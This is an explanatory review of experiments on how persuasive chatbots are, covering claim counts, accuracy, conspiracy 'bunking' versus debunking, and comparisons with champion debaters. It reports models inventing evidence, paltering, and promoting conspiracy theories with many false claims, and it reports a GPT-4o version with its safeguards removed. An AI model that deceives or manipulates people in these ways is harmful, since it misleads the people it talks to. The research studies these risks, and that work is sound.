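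Storytelling was no more persuasive than the basic instruction, and moral reframing was less persuasive. If chatbots persuade through superhuman skill, both techniques might be expected to help, so the result counts against that explanation, at least for these models. But the models may have used the techniques poorly. GPT-4o's grades of 1,000 conversations indicated that models mostly followed their instructions, but no human checked those grades or judged the quality of the stories. People may also find personal stories and sympathetic listening less convincing when they come from a machine. Deep canvassing was at a further disadvantage because the model had to spend the early turns of a conversation of about seven turns asking questions.

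Deep canvassing, the least effective technique, still worked fairly well. Its effect was nearly 7 percentage points (8.3 minus 1.5), in conversations with very few checkable claims.

### Personal data

The researchers also tested arguments tailored to personal data. In the first experiment, half of the persuading models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the open models and the judge. Across these methods, personal data added 0.4 percentage points (pp) to an effect of 8.5 pp, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6. No method added as much as 1 pp.

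In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 participants held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic information about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it. If the odds were even to begin with, that increase would raise the probability from 50% to 64%. Without the information, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over human opponents.

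The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal data, which isolates the data's effect. They also had tens of thousands of conversations. The interval around the 81% figure runs from 26% to 161%, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

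Tailoring may still help persuade people, even though personal data produced only a small gain. A model without the data could still respond to what the participant wrote, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that answering someone's own reasons matters a good deal. Knowing the person's age and party in advance seems to add little to that.

### What the number of claims explains

Across the eight instructions, models that made more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, though its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

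The researchers then estimated how much of the difference between all their conditions this could explain, counting every combination of model, training, instruction and personal data. They compared three equations for people's final opinions. One used only the starting opinion and the experiment. The next added the number of claims expected in each condition, and the last added a machine-learning prediction of how much each condition would change opinions. R², the share of variation in opinions that an equation captures, gives the result:

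share explained by claims = (R² with claims − R² without) ÷ (R² with the full prediction − R² without)

The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions overall, and 75% among the commercially trained models. This does not mean that claims produced 44% of the persuasion, and it leaves open why talking to a chatbot persuades people at all. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At 0.30 percentage points each, they would account for 1.7 points of the average effect of 9.4 points. This is a rough estimate, because the first few claims may be worth more than later ones, but the moral and deep-canvassing conversations also suggest that much of the effect does not need many claims.

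That may be compatible with the conspiracy experiment, where banning facts removed about two thirds of the effect, because the No Facts instruction excluded more than the claim counter measures. For example, someone can argue that a congestion charge is unfair to people who have no other way to get to work. The instruction would have forbidden that argument, but the claim counter would not count it because it contains nothing a fact-checker could look up. Reasons of this kind may account for much of the persuasion in political conversations.

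The two versions of GPT-4o fit the idea that volume persuades remarkably well. The figures come from the third experiment.

| Version and instruction | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, other instructions | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| August 2024, information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| March 2025, other instructions | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
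| March 2025, information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |

With the information instruction, the newer version made 17 more claims than the older one. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, that predicts a persuasive advantage of 5.1 points, and the actual advantage was 5.0 points.

The number of claims explains other results poorly. Given the same instruction, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5 pp. In the third experiment, the social-norms instruction led to nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction but persuaded slightly less. In the open models, reward modeling added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would predict a gain of about 0.35 pp, but it produced a gain of 2.3 pp. The reward model must have been selecting for something besides quantity, perhaps more relevant claims or better wording.

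### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the differences in persuasion between instructions are effects of the instructions, but they didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The information instruction also told the model to use analogies, correct misconceptions, cite specific studies, build a logical case and present everything "clearly and authoritatively". A model following it may write longer messages, organize them better and sound more confident. Even if the confident tone caused all the persuasion and the extra claims had no effect, the researchers would still have found that the instructions producing more claims persuaded more.

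Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot, a measure that did not depend on the claim counter. Across instructions, this correlated with persuasion even more closely, at 0.90. The result makes a counting error a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out confidence or structure, which may also make people feel that they have learned something. Participants who had just changed their minds also had a reason to say they had learned a lot.

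A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping length, tone and organization the same. The Concise chatbot in the conspiracy experiment is only a partial test because its messages were also shorter. The same caution applies to later comparisons with human persuaders, which also used claim counts.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The automated checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell in most of the conditions that increased persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the older one, and the information instruction widened the gap between them. GPT-4.5 also became less accurate with that instruction, falling from 70% to 56% in the second experiment. Reward modeling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points, while training by imitation, which hardly changed persuasion, raised it by 5.

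To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the researchers used machine learning to find the combinations of model, training, instruction and personal data predicted to persuade most. Conversations using these combinations moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

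These results don't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. With the information instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It averaged roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about nine accurate and two inaccurate for the older version. A model that has to produce nearly 30 claims in a short conversation may run out of well-established facts and use weaker claims.

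The researchers ran one test of whether invented information makes a model more persuasive. They told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use invented information, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information instruction. Persuasion fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.3. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model barely followed the instruction, and the test provides little evidence about what a skilled liar could achieve.

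They also compared conditions while accounting for the total number of claims:

opinion change = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims

The results give no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. If they did, c would be positive, and it was never significantly positive. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an accurate claim was associated with 0.31 percentage points more persuasion and an inaccurate one with almost none. This difference may partly reflect Grok-3, which made many inaccurate claims and persuaded less than the other models for reasons that could have nothing to do with accuracy. In the first set of conversations, c was an implausible −3.5, probably because the smallest models were bad at both facts and persuasion. The results therefore can't show that people reliably recognize false claims.

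### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, finds these results reassuring because models persuade as people do, through evidence and argument more than psychological tricks. He expects that people who hear one side from a chatbot will usually hear the other side too. He argues that as long as conversation, the media and fact-checkers help people agree on some features of the world, persuasion "has to work with the grain of reality", and whoever's case best fits the truth has the advantage. In his view, a chatbot that keeps lying will lose people's trust and therefore its power to persuade them.

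This limit was hard to see within a single conversation. The newer GPT-4o was most persuasive when the checker rated 38% of its claims inaccurate. Stafford acknowledges the problem and compares such a model to a bullshitter, who chooses words for how they sound and doesn't care whether they are true. He answers that people will learn to distrust the model over time.

The experiments didn't last long enough to test that, and there are reasons to doubt it. People can only learn from a false claim if they discover it's false. Someone who relies on a bad weather forecast finds out the same day, but someone who hears a wrong figure about the cost of a housing policy may never find out. Those who do may come to distrust all chatbots, including the accurate ones, so being accurate would give a chatbot no advantage.

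The evidence better supports Stafford's claims that the models had no special technique that worked without argument and that invented information brought no measurable benefit. Testing his larger claim, that the side closer to the truth will have the advantage, needs a different kind of experiment, because most of the 707 issues were policy questions on which each side can find real evidence. Researchers later used conspiracy theories to compare true and false positions directly, and in some cases they required the model to be truthful.

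## Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

There is much less real evidence for a false conspiracy theory than for most policy positions, so it is a better test of whether a chatbot needs the truth to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reported three experiments with such theories in January 2026 in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In July they added a fourth and retitled the paper *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The July version covers 3,996 American adults, up from 2,724.

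Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. As in the earlier conspiracy experiments, a model summarized the answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100, and the conversation began with the participant's own description. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that would argue for the theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). Because assignment was random, both groups brought a similar mix of theories, including ones about the Kennedy assassination, the Moon landings and 9/11.

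Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the information might be inaccurate. In three of the four experiments, the chatbot was told to argue like a confident expert and was allowed to invent evidence for either side. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

### The same distance in both directions

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, had altered so that it rarely refused requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, and the third used the standard model under a truth constraint. The average changes in belief in the table come from the January version.

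| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, with a truth constraint | 4.8 | 11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in persuasiveness between arguing for conspiracy theories ("bunking") and arguing against them ("debunking") was small enough to be due to chance. The July version reports the same result. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

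These results count against the idea that AI persuades because what it argues for is true. Evidence could still have played a role, because both chatbots offered plenty of it. In the first experiment, the automated checker rated as false 26.5% of the claims supporting the bunking chatbot's side and 11.8% of those supporting the debunking chatbot's side. Most of the bunker's claims were accurate and the debunker also made some false ones, so the quality of their evidence differed less than you might expect when one chatbot argues for a false conclusion and the other for a true one.

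The equality is also less exact than it looks, because there was no control group to show whether ratings drifted on their own. Costello and colleagues measured a 1.4-point drop after irrelevant chats with GPT-5.2. If undecided people drift down by the same amount, the first chatbot actually raised belief by 15.1 points and lowered it by 10.7. An upward drift would mean it raised belief by less than measured and lowered it by more. The gap between the two groups would be 25.8 points in either case, so chatbots clearly moved people a long way, but it is less certain which direction was easier.

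Word count explains little of the difference between the versions. The chatbot without safeguards wrote about 820 words per conversation and the standard one about 1,250, but they were about equally persuasive.

### When the model has to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let the model invent evidence. They told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking lost more than half of its effect, for two reasons.

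First, the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the bunking conversations, while 0.5% of the debunking conversations went off course. The researchers read 60 of the failed bunking conversations and found that the model often started giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model did not comply, about as much as if it had been told to debunk.

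Second, the model was less persuasive even when it did as instructed. In those conversations, bunking kept 64% of the standard model's effect and 57% of the effect of the version without safeguards, which comes to between 7 and 8 points. The two reasons can be combined into a rough check on the overall result:

0.852 × 7.7 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.4 points

That is close to the measured 4.8. If the model had always argued for the theory, the constraint would have reduced the effect from 11.9 to about 7.7 points, a loss of about 4. The conversations that went the other way reduced it by about 3 more. The researchers attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply, but on this estimate its weaker arguments mattered slightly more.

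Comparing the bunking conversations in which the model complied with all the debunking ones would be misleading, because the model may have complied mainly when the theory was more plausible. So the researchers kept only the debunking conversations in which they determined the model would also have agreed to promote the theory. In this matched comparison, bunking was 3.1 points weaker than debunking, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1. This is a small and uncertain truth advantage, and the researchers label the analysis exploratory.

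The model was about a third less persuasive when it had to stop lying, which counts against the superhuman-skill explanation and suggests that false claims produced part of the persuasion in the earlier experiments.

The size of that part is harder to estimate. The researchers ran the third experiment separately instead of randomly assigning people to a constrained or an unconstrained model, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second. Debunking worked about as well in both experiments, which is some evidence that the younger participants were not just harder to persuade. The instruction to be truthful may also have led the model to add qualifications or mention the official account, which could have made it less convincing even if the falsehoods it left out would not have persuaded anyone.

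### Misleading with true statements

The constrained model could still raise belief by paltering. Suppose someone half-suspects that a mayor had the town library burned down for the insurance money. A chatbot tells them that the town increased the library's insurance three months before the fire, that the alarm was switched off that night, and that the mayor's brother-in-law owned the land next door. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the town increases the insurance on all its buildings every January, and that the alarm was off because electricians were replacing the faulty wiring that caused the fire.

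The listener needs the missing context, but can only ask for it if they suspect something is missing. An instruction to be accurate doesn't clearly forbid paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, unless the model applies the instruction to the impression its argument leaves as well as to each sentence.

In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. These increases were close to the averages for all bunking conversations, so widespread falsehood was evidently not necessary. However, a conversation with high average accuracy could still contain one or two false claims, and one of those could be the claim that ties the others together.

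This result is in tension with the effect of the truth constraint. If the most accurate conversations in the second experiment were nearly as persuasive as the rest, banning false claims should have reduced persuasion only slightly, but it reduced the effect by about a third even when the model complied. The researchers did not choose at random which conversations would be accurate, so the accurate ones may have concerned theories with better evidence. Another possibility is that an unconstrained model can be accurate but completely one-sided, while a model told to be truthful is more likely to supply context that weakens its case. If so, the constraint worked partly by reducing paltering, and lies mattered less than the drop suggests.

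The factual-style explanation sets too high a standard for the evidence. Evidence seems to persuade an undecided listener if it is relevant and looks sound, and a model with extensive knowledge can assemble such evidence for many false theories. Listeners may well respond to evidence and still be unable to tell, in a conversation of a few minutes, what the model has left out.

### Four newer models

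The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most advanced available at the time. The models kept their ordinary safeguards and had permission to invent evidence. The table covers the bunking conversations.

| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
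| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was better at promoting conspiracy theories than at refuting them, while Gemini was better at refuting them. Averaged over the three models, belief moved about 20 points in each direction, so the January result also held for models from three other companies. The effects were larger than GPT-4o's. That may be because the newer models are more persuasive, or because they wrote about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o and their conversations took a median of 9.6 minutes instead of 5 or 6.

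Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's smaller effect on belief partly reflects the 12% of conversations in which it did not promote the theory. But the results don't support the idea that freedom to invent the most compelling argument imaginable makes a chatbot much more persuasive.

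Unlike the other three companies' models, GPT-5.2 resisted instructions to promote a theory. It openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. The January version had reported, based on GPT-4o alone, that safeguards made little difference. The July version shows that a capable commercial model can resist this use without a special instruction.

So the worry behind the superhuman-skill explanation is only partly justified. Whoever wrote the instructions could decide what Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for, but the company that trained GPT-5.2 had usually already decided what that model would argue for. The experiments also don't show that the persuasion was superhuman, because they included no human persuaders. A skilled human advocate of conspiracy theories might also change undecided people's beliefs a lot.

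### Very large changes and corrections

Debunking produced more very large shifts, such as those of 40 points or more, in all four experiments. If the averages are similar, bunking must have produced more shifts of moderate size or moved fewer people the wrong way.

The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a great deal. This is plausible because one fact can discredit a theory, for example if its central document turns out to be a forgery, whereas suspicious details usually make a theory more likely without proving it. A factual-style persuader with good evidence would then have an advantage that the averages do not show. But the researchers did not describe how the arguments that produced large shifts differed from the others, so this explanation remains a guess.

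Because the researchers had deliberately misled participants, they also had to correct the false claims afterward. After a bunking conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory typically ended up lower than it had been before the experiment.

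In the fourth experiment, people who had been through debunking also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower. Participants therefore seem to have responded to the second chatbot's arguments rather than simply turning against whatever the first one told them.

In the experiment, the correction came within minutes, from a chatbot that knew exactly what the participant had heard, and after a notice had discredited the first chatbot. A correction outside an experiment is unlikely to have these advantages. The notice and the conversation always came together, so their separate effects are unknown. The notice also made it obvious which answer the researchers considered right. The result supports the hope that people can recover when they hear the other side, but somebody has to know they were misled and reach them.

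### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote one imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and one after, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each publicly. The researchers counted people as willing to post if they rated that likelihood above 50. Five language models judged whether the posts supported or opposed the theory. On a sample of 150 posts, the models agreed with a human coder about the direction 87% of the time.

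The direction of the argument made a large difference to what participants were willing to post. After debunking, the share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking raised willingness to post in support by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. Willingness showed no clear change with Gemini and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, in line with that model's arguments. In the conversations where the model complied, debunking changed willingness to post about three times as much as bunking did.

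So people who had come to find a theory more plausible were still reluctant to say so in public. The gap was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved toward the chatbot's side. The researchers suggest that people are careful about sharing things that may be false because this can damage their reputation.

They describe this as a truth advantage in sharing, but it could equally come from the stigma of conspiracy theories, whether or not a particular theory is true. Someone who has become fairly convinced that a government agency hid something may still not want their colleagues to see them say so. An experiment on false claims that carry no stigma, such as a wrong figure about school spending, would help to separate caution about falsehood from fear of looking foolish. The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers reasonably did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

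### Which chatbot people preferred

Participants also rated the chatbot they had talked to. They considered the bunking chatbot's arguments stronger, and found it more informative and more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking. The two chatbots received similar ratings for how unbiased they seemed, although both were told to argue for one side, and one argued for a conspiracy theory.

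One reason for the difference may be that people have usually heard the official account already, so the case for a conspiracy theory gives them more new information. This would also fit the view that information persuades.

People may not generally prefer the bunking chatbot. In July the researchers pooled all four experiments, kept only the conversations where the model complied, and combined the ratings of argument strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality into one score. Participants rated the *debunking* chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher on this score, and trust in AI was also slightly higher after debunking. This conflicts with the January finding, which the July abstract repeats. Both findings could be right if people liked the newer models much better as debunkers.

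Even the pooled result gives little evidence that people noticed false claims, since the debunking chatbot's lead in the ratings was no larger in conversations that contained more falsehoods. Factual style may therefore help a dishonest chatbot as much as an honest one. The bunking chatbot had an even manner and gave plenty of details, and listeners may judge fairness by those qualities.

People's attitudes to AI also predicted how far they would move. The researchers estimated how far apart the two chatbots would leave similar participants, and this swing ranged from 17.5 points in the quarter who were hardest to move to 39.1 in the quarter who were easiest. It was larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among those who used it more often. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably associated with it. Stafford predicted that people would learn from experience to discount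 what chatbots tell them. The result for frequent users fits that prediction, but people who use AI often may differ from others in many ways.

### The choice of undecided participants

In their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory. That would not have worked here, because someone who rates a theory at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to move up. Undecided participants make the comparison fair because someone at 50 can move equally far in either direction.

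They may also make it easier for false claims to persuade. People who are unsure about a theory often know too little about it to check a chatbot's claims. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a truth advantage on quiz questions only when people started out confident. A chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory might do much worse with someone who had read a lot about the subject.

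Another difficulty is that participants chose their theories because they seemed neither clearly true nor clearly false. One common choice, that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, is still disputed, so a chatbot that argued for it was not necessarily arguing for something false. The more theories like this the participants chose, the smaller any truth advantage would appear. The researchers could test this by comparing bunking and debunking only for theories that the evidence firmly contradicts.

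The result also doesn't extend to people who reject a theory outright, because these experiments excluded everyone who started at 25 or below. Persuading firm skeptics to believe a theory would be stronger evidence of superhuman skill. With the original GPT-4o chatbots, someone who started at 50 would on average have ended at about 62 to 64, leaning toward the theory but far from certain of it.

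## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A chatbot that shifts beliefs by 12 or 20 points could still be no better than a good human advocate. Early comparisons with experts were close. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested single written messages on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivaled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five raters judged each anonymized debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21. It generally beat the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and matched them on evidence and originality.

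Those raters watched two sides argue. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer models and much stronger human opponents talked directly to the people they were trying to persuade.

### The human opponents

The three studies of opinion change followed the standard design, with 16,088 conversations and 4,055 participants. Each persuasive conversation was about one of ten British policy positions, such as raising the state pension age, and the persuader was either a human or an AI. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants could come back for up to five sessions, each on a different issue.

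The AI side consisted of six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to lead with information, the technique that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
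| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | The issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
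| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from a pooled analysis of the three studies, in which AI's own effect was about 12.9 pp. The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second study alone, where AI's effect was about 13.8 pp.

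The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary online workers who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted to argue the positions on which they expected to be most persuasive. Their bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by their effect relative to AI's, so a debater who was half as persuasive as AI received £7.50.

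The canvassers had the most experience, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but they had no paid preparation and no practice on the platform. Their work also does not train them to argue in typed messages about subjects like the Parthenon Marbles, so their result is weaker evidence of the limits of human persuasion than the debaters' result.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders. AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the lower quartile of knowledge and 5.4 at the upper), as one would expect if people were persuaded largely by learning new information.

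In the first two studies, participants were more likely to drop out of the human groups than the AI or control groups, which could have distorted the comparison. AI still led when the researchers calculated bounds that assumed the most unfavorable pattern of dropout.

### Looking for one person who could match it

Because a group average can hide an exceptionally persuasive person, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies. They counted the coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 points below AI.

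A random layperson held only about eight conversations, so a few receptive partners could make a mediocre persuader look highly skilled. The statistical model corrects for this by pulling each person's estimate toward their group's average, but this also makes a truly exceptional persuader harder to identify.

Without that correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's by the conventional test. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance. People who match AI in this format must therefore be rare, but each person had too few conversations to rule out that any of those three did.

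### Coaching the debaters

After the first study, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could use it to talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the AI's instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the participant's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

After coaching, they wrote more like the AI. Their messages were about 10 words (19%) longer, and they made 1.6 (54%) more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

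In the analysis that combined the first two studies, AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points. About half of that change came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest came from AI being slightly less persuasive in the second study.

### Holding the AI to human speed

In the first study, debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI averaged 294 words and began to reply in less than a second. For the second study, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write messages of a little over 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. They randomly assigned participants to this constrained AI, the ordinary AI, a coached debater or the control group.

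The wait was easy to impose, but the models kept missing their word limit. The researchers therefore changed the limit every day so that the average over the whole study would come out right:

next target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (54 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 50 words. The method matches only the average length, so individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

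The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval from 1.7 pp behind to 1.6 pp ahead). It was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the ordinary AI, so the constraint removed AI's entire lead over its best opponents.

But the constrained AI still moved opinion by about 9.7 percentage points, 70% as much as the ordinary AI. That is about 5 points more than the random laypeople achieved in the first study and nearly 3 more than the canvassers in the third. These comparisons are rough because they are across studies. They suggest that AI needs to write quickly and at length to beat champions who have trained against it, but not to beat ordinary people.

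### Length, delay or facts

The constraint shortened the AI's messages, made participants wait for them, and reduced the average number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Any of these changes could explain why the AI lost the 4.2 points.

Boredom could help explain why the constrained AI was less persuasive than the ordinary AI. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 294-word message from the ordinary AI would take over a minute to read, so participants spent much of the conversation reading. Those who talked to the constrained AI could read each message in about 13 seconds and then spent most of their time waiting. But they did not give up sooner, averaging 6.4 turns per conversation, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary AI and 4.7 for the coached debaters. The ordinary AI's advantage evidently did not come from keeping people talking for more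 turns, though bored participants may still have paid less attention.

Participants' ratings of their partner point toward lost information. Under the constraint, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7 points. The AI seemed more human, by 7.5 points, but this evidently did not make up for saying less.

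Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the constraint mainly affected information, not warmth or rapport. Their reading is reasonable, but people gave the ratings after the conversation, and those who had not changed their minds had a reason to call the arguments weak, whatever the real cause of their not being persuaded. Enjoyment also fell by more than half as much as the information ratings did, so the delay may have mattered.

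Separating the effect of length from the effect of facts is even harder. The Concise chatbot in the conspiracy experiment wrote half as much without being less persuasive, but that was still nearly 600 words per conversation. The constrained AI had about 340 words, less than a fifth of what the ordinary AI wrote. With so few words, it may have made claims without explaining why they mattered.

### How closely claims tracked persuasion

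Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions, made up of human groups and AI models. Conditions with more fact-checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the fit was very close:

persuasive effect = a + b × log(claims)

The logarithm means that doubling the number of claims always adds the same amount, so going from 3 claims to 6 adds as much as going from 15 to 30. The equation explained 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). It fitted about as well for humans alone and for AI alone, although the human fit is based on a handful of groups.

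The logarithmic relationship also helps reconcile the result with the 2025 experiments, where each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 pp. The actual reduction was 4.2 pp, which makes sense if the thirtieth claim adds less than the third.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims, which suggests that listeners could not reliably tell good evidence from bad. Participants' impressions of accuracy also had a correlation of only 0.05 with the claims' actual accuracy. Some models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

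Both results count against the idea that AI persuades because its evidence is good. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.75 is the weaker evidence because, with only 13 data points, one or two unusual models could produce that gap. Inaccurate claims had also appeared to add almost nothing in the third of the 2025 experiments. The near-zero correlation is stronger evidence because it concerns what listeners can detect, and participants who can't tell which claims are false can't discount them during the conversation.

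As with the 19 models tested earlier, nobody assigned the number of claims at random, so people may be persuaded by something that accompanies claims, such as confidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* examined conviction markers as a possible source of AI's advantage, and raters in the study by Belluzzo and colleagues found Llama more confident than its human opponents. A 294-word message has room for several statistics and several words like "clearly" and "certainly", and cutting it to about 50 words removes both. The throughput test therefore can't show whether audiences respond to the facts or to how sure the persuader sounds.

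### Five claims against twelve

The coached debaters fit this account poorly. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a rise of 54%, so they must have made about 3 before (1.6 ÷ 0.54) and between 4 and 5 afterward. The constrained AI made about 12 but was equally persuasive.

The relationship between claims and persuasion predicts that the debaters would be less persuasive than the constrained AI, but the two tied. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12, or about 1.6 halvings, reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, or 2.6 points per halving. Going from 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6 takes another 1.4 halvings. At the same rate, the debaters should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the constrained AI, but the interval around the tie allows a deficit of only 1.6 points.

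The estimate of 4 to 5 claims is approximate. It comes from the 40 debaters whose conversations were fact-checked in both studies. If the 54% is an average of individual percentages, the estimate is somewhat off, but probably not by enough to bring the debaters near 12.

The debaters also did not make up the difference by writing more. Their messages had grown to about 61 words, slightly longer than the constrained AI's, but their conversations had fewer turns, so they wrote about 290 words per conversation and the AI about 340. The AI made about 3.5 claims per 100 words and the debaters about 1.6, but the AI's extra claims brought no visible gain in persuasion.

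Two explanations seem plausible. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, because they chose facts that suited the person or added reasons that a fact-checker would not count. "You would be asking bricklayers to work until they are 70" contains little to check, but it may persuade someone who has a bricklayer in the family. Human persuaders may also be better at learning such things about a person. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (UBC Science, 2025) describes a small University of British Columbia study in which 33 people pretended to be considering a change such as becoming vegan. They found GPT-4 more persuasive than the human persuaders, and it made more arguments and wrote more, but the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the participant.

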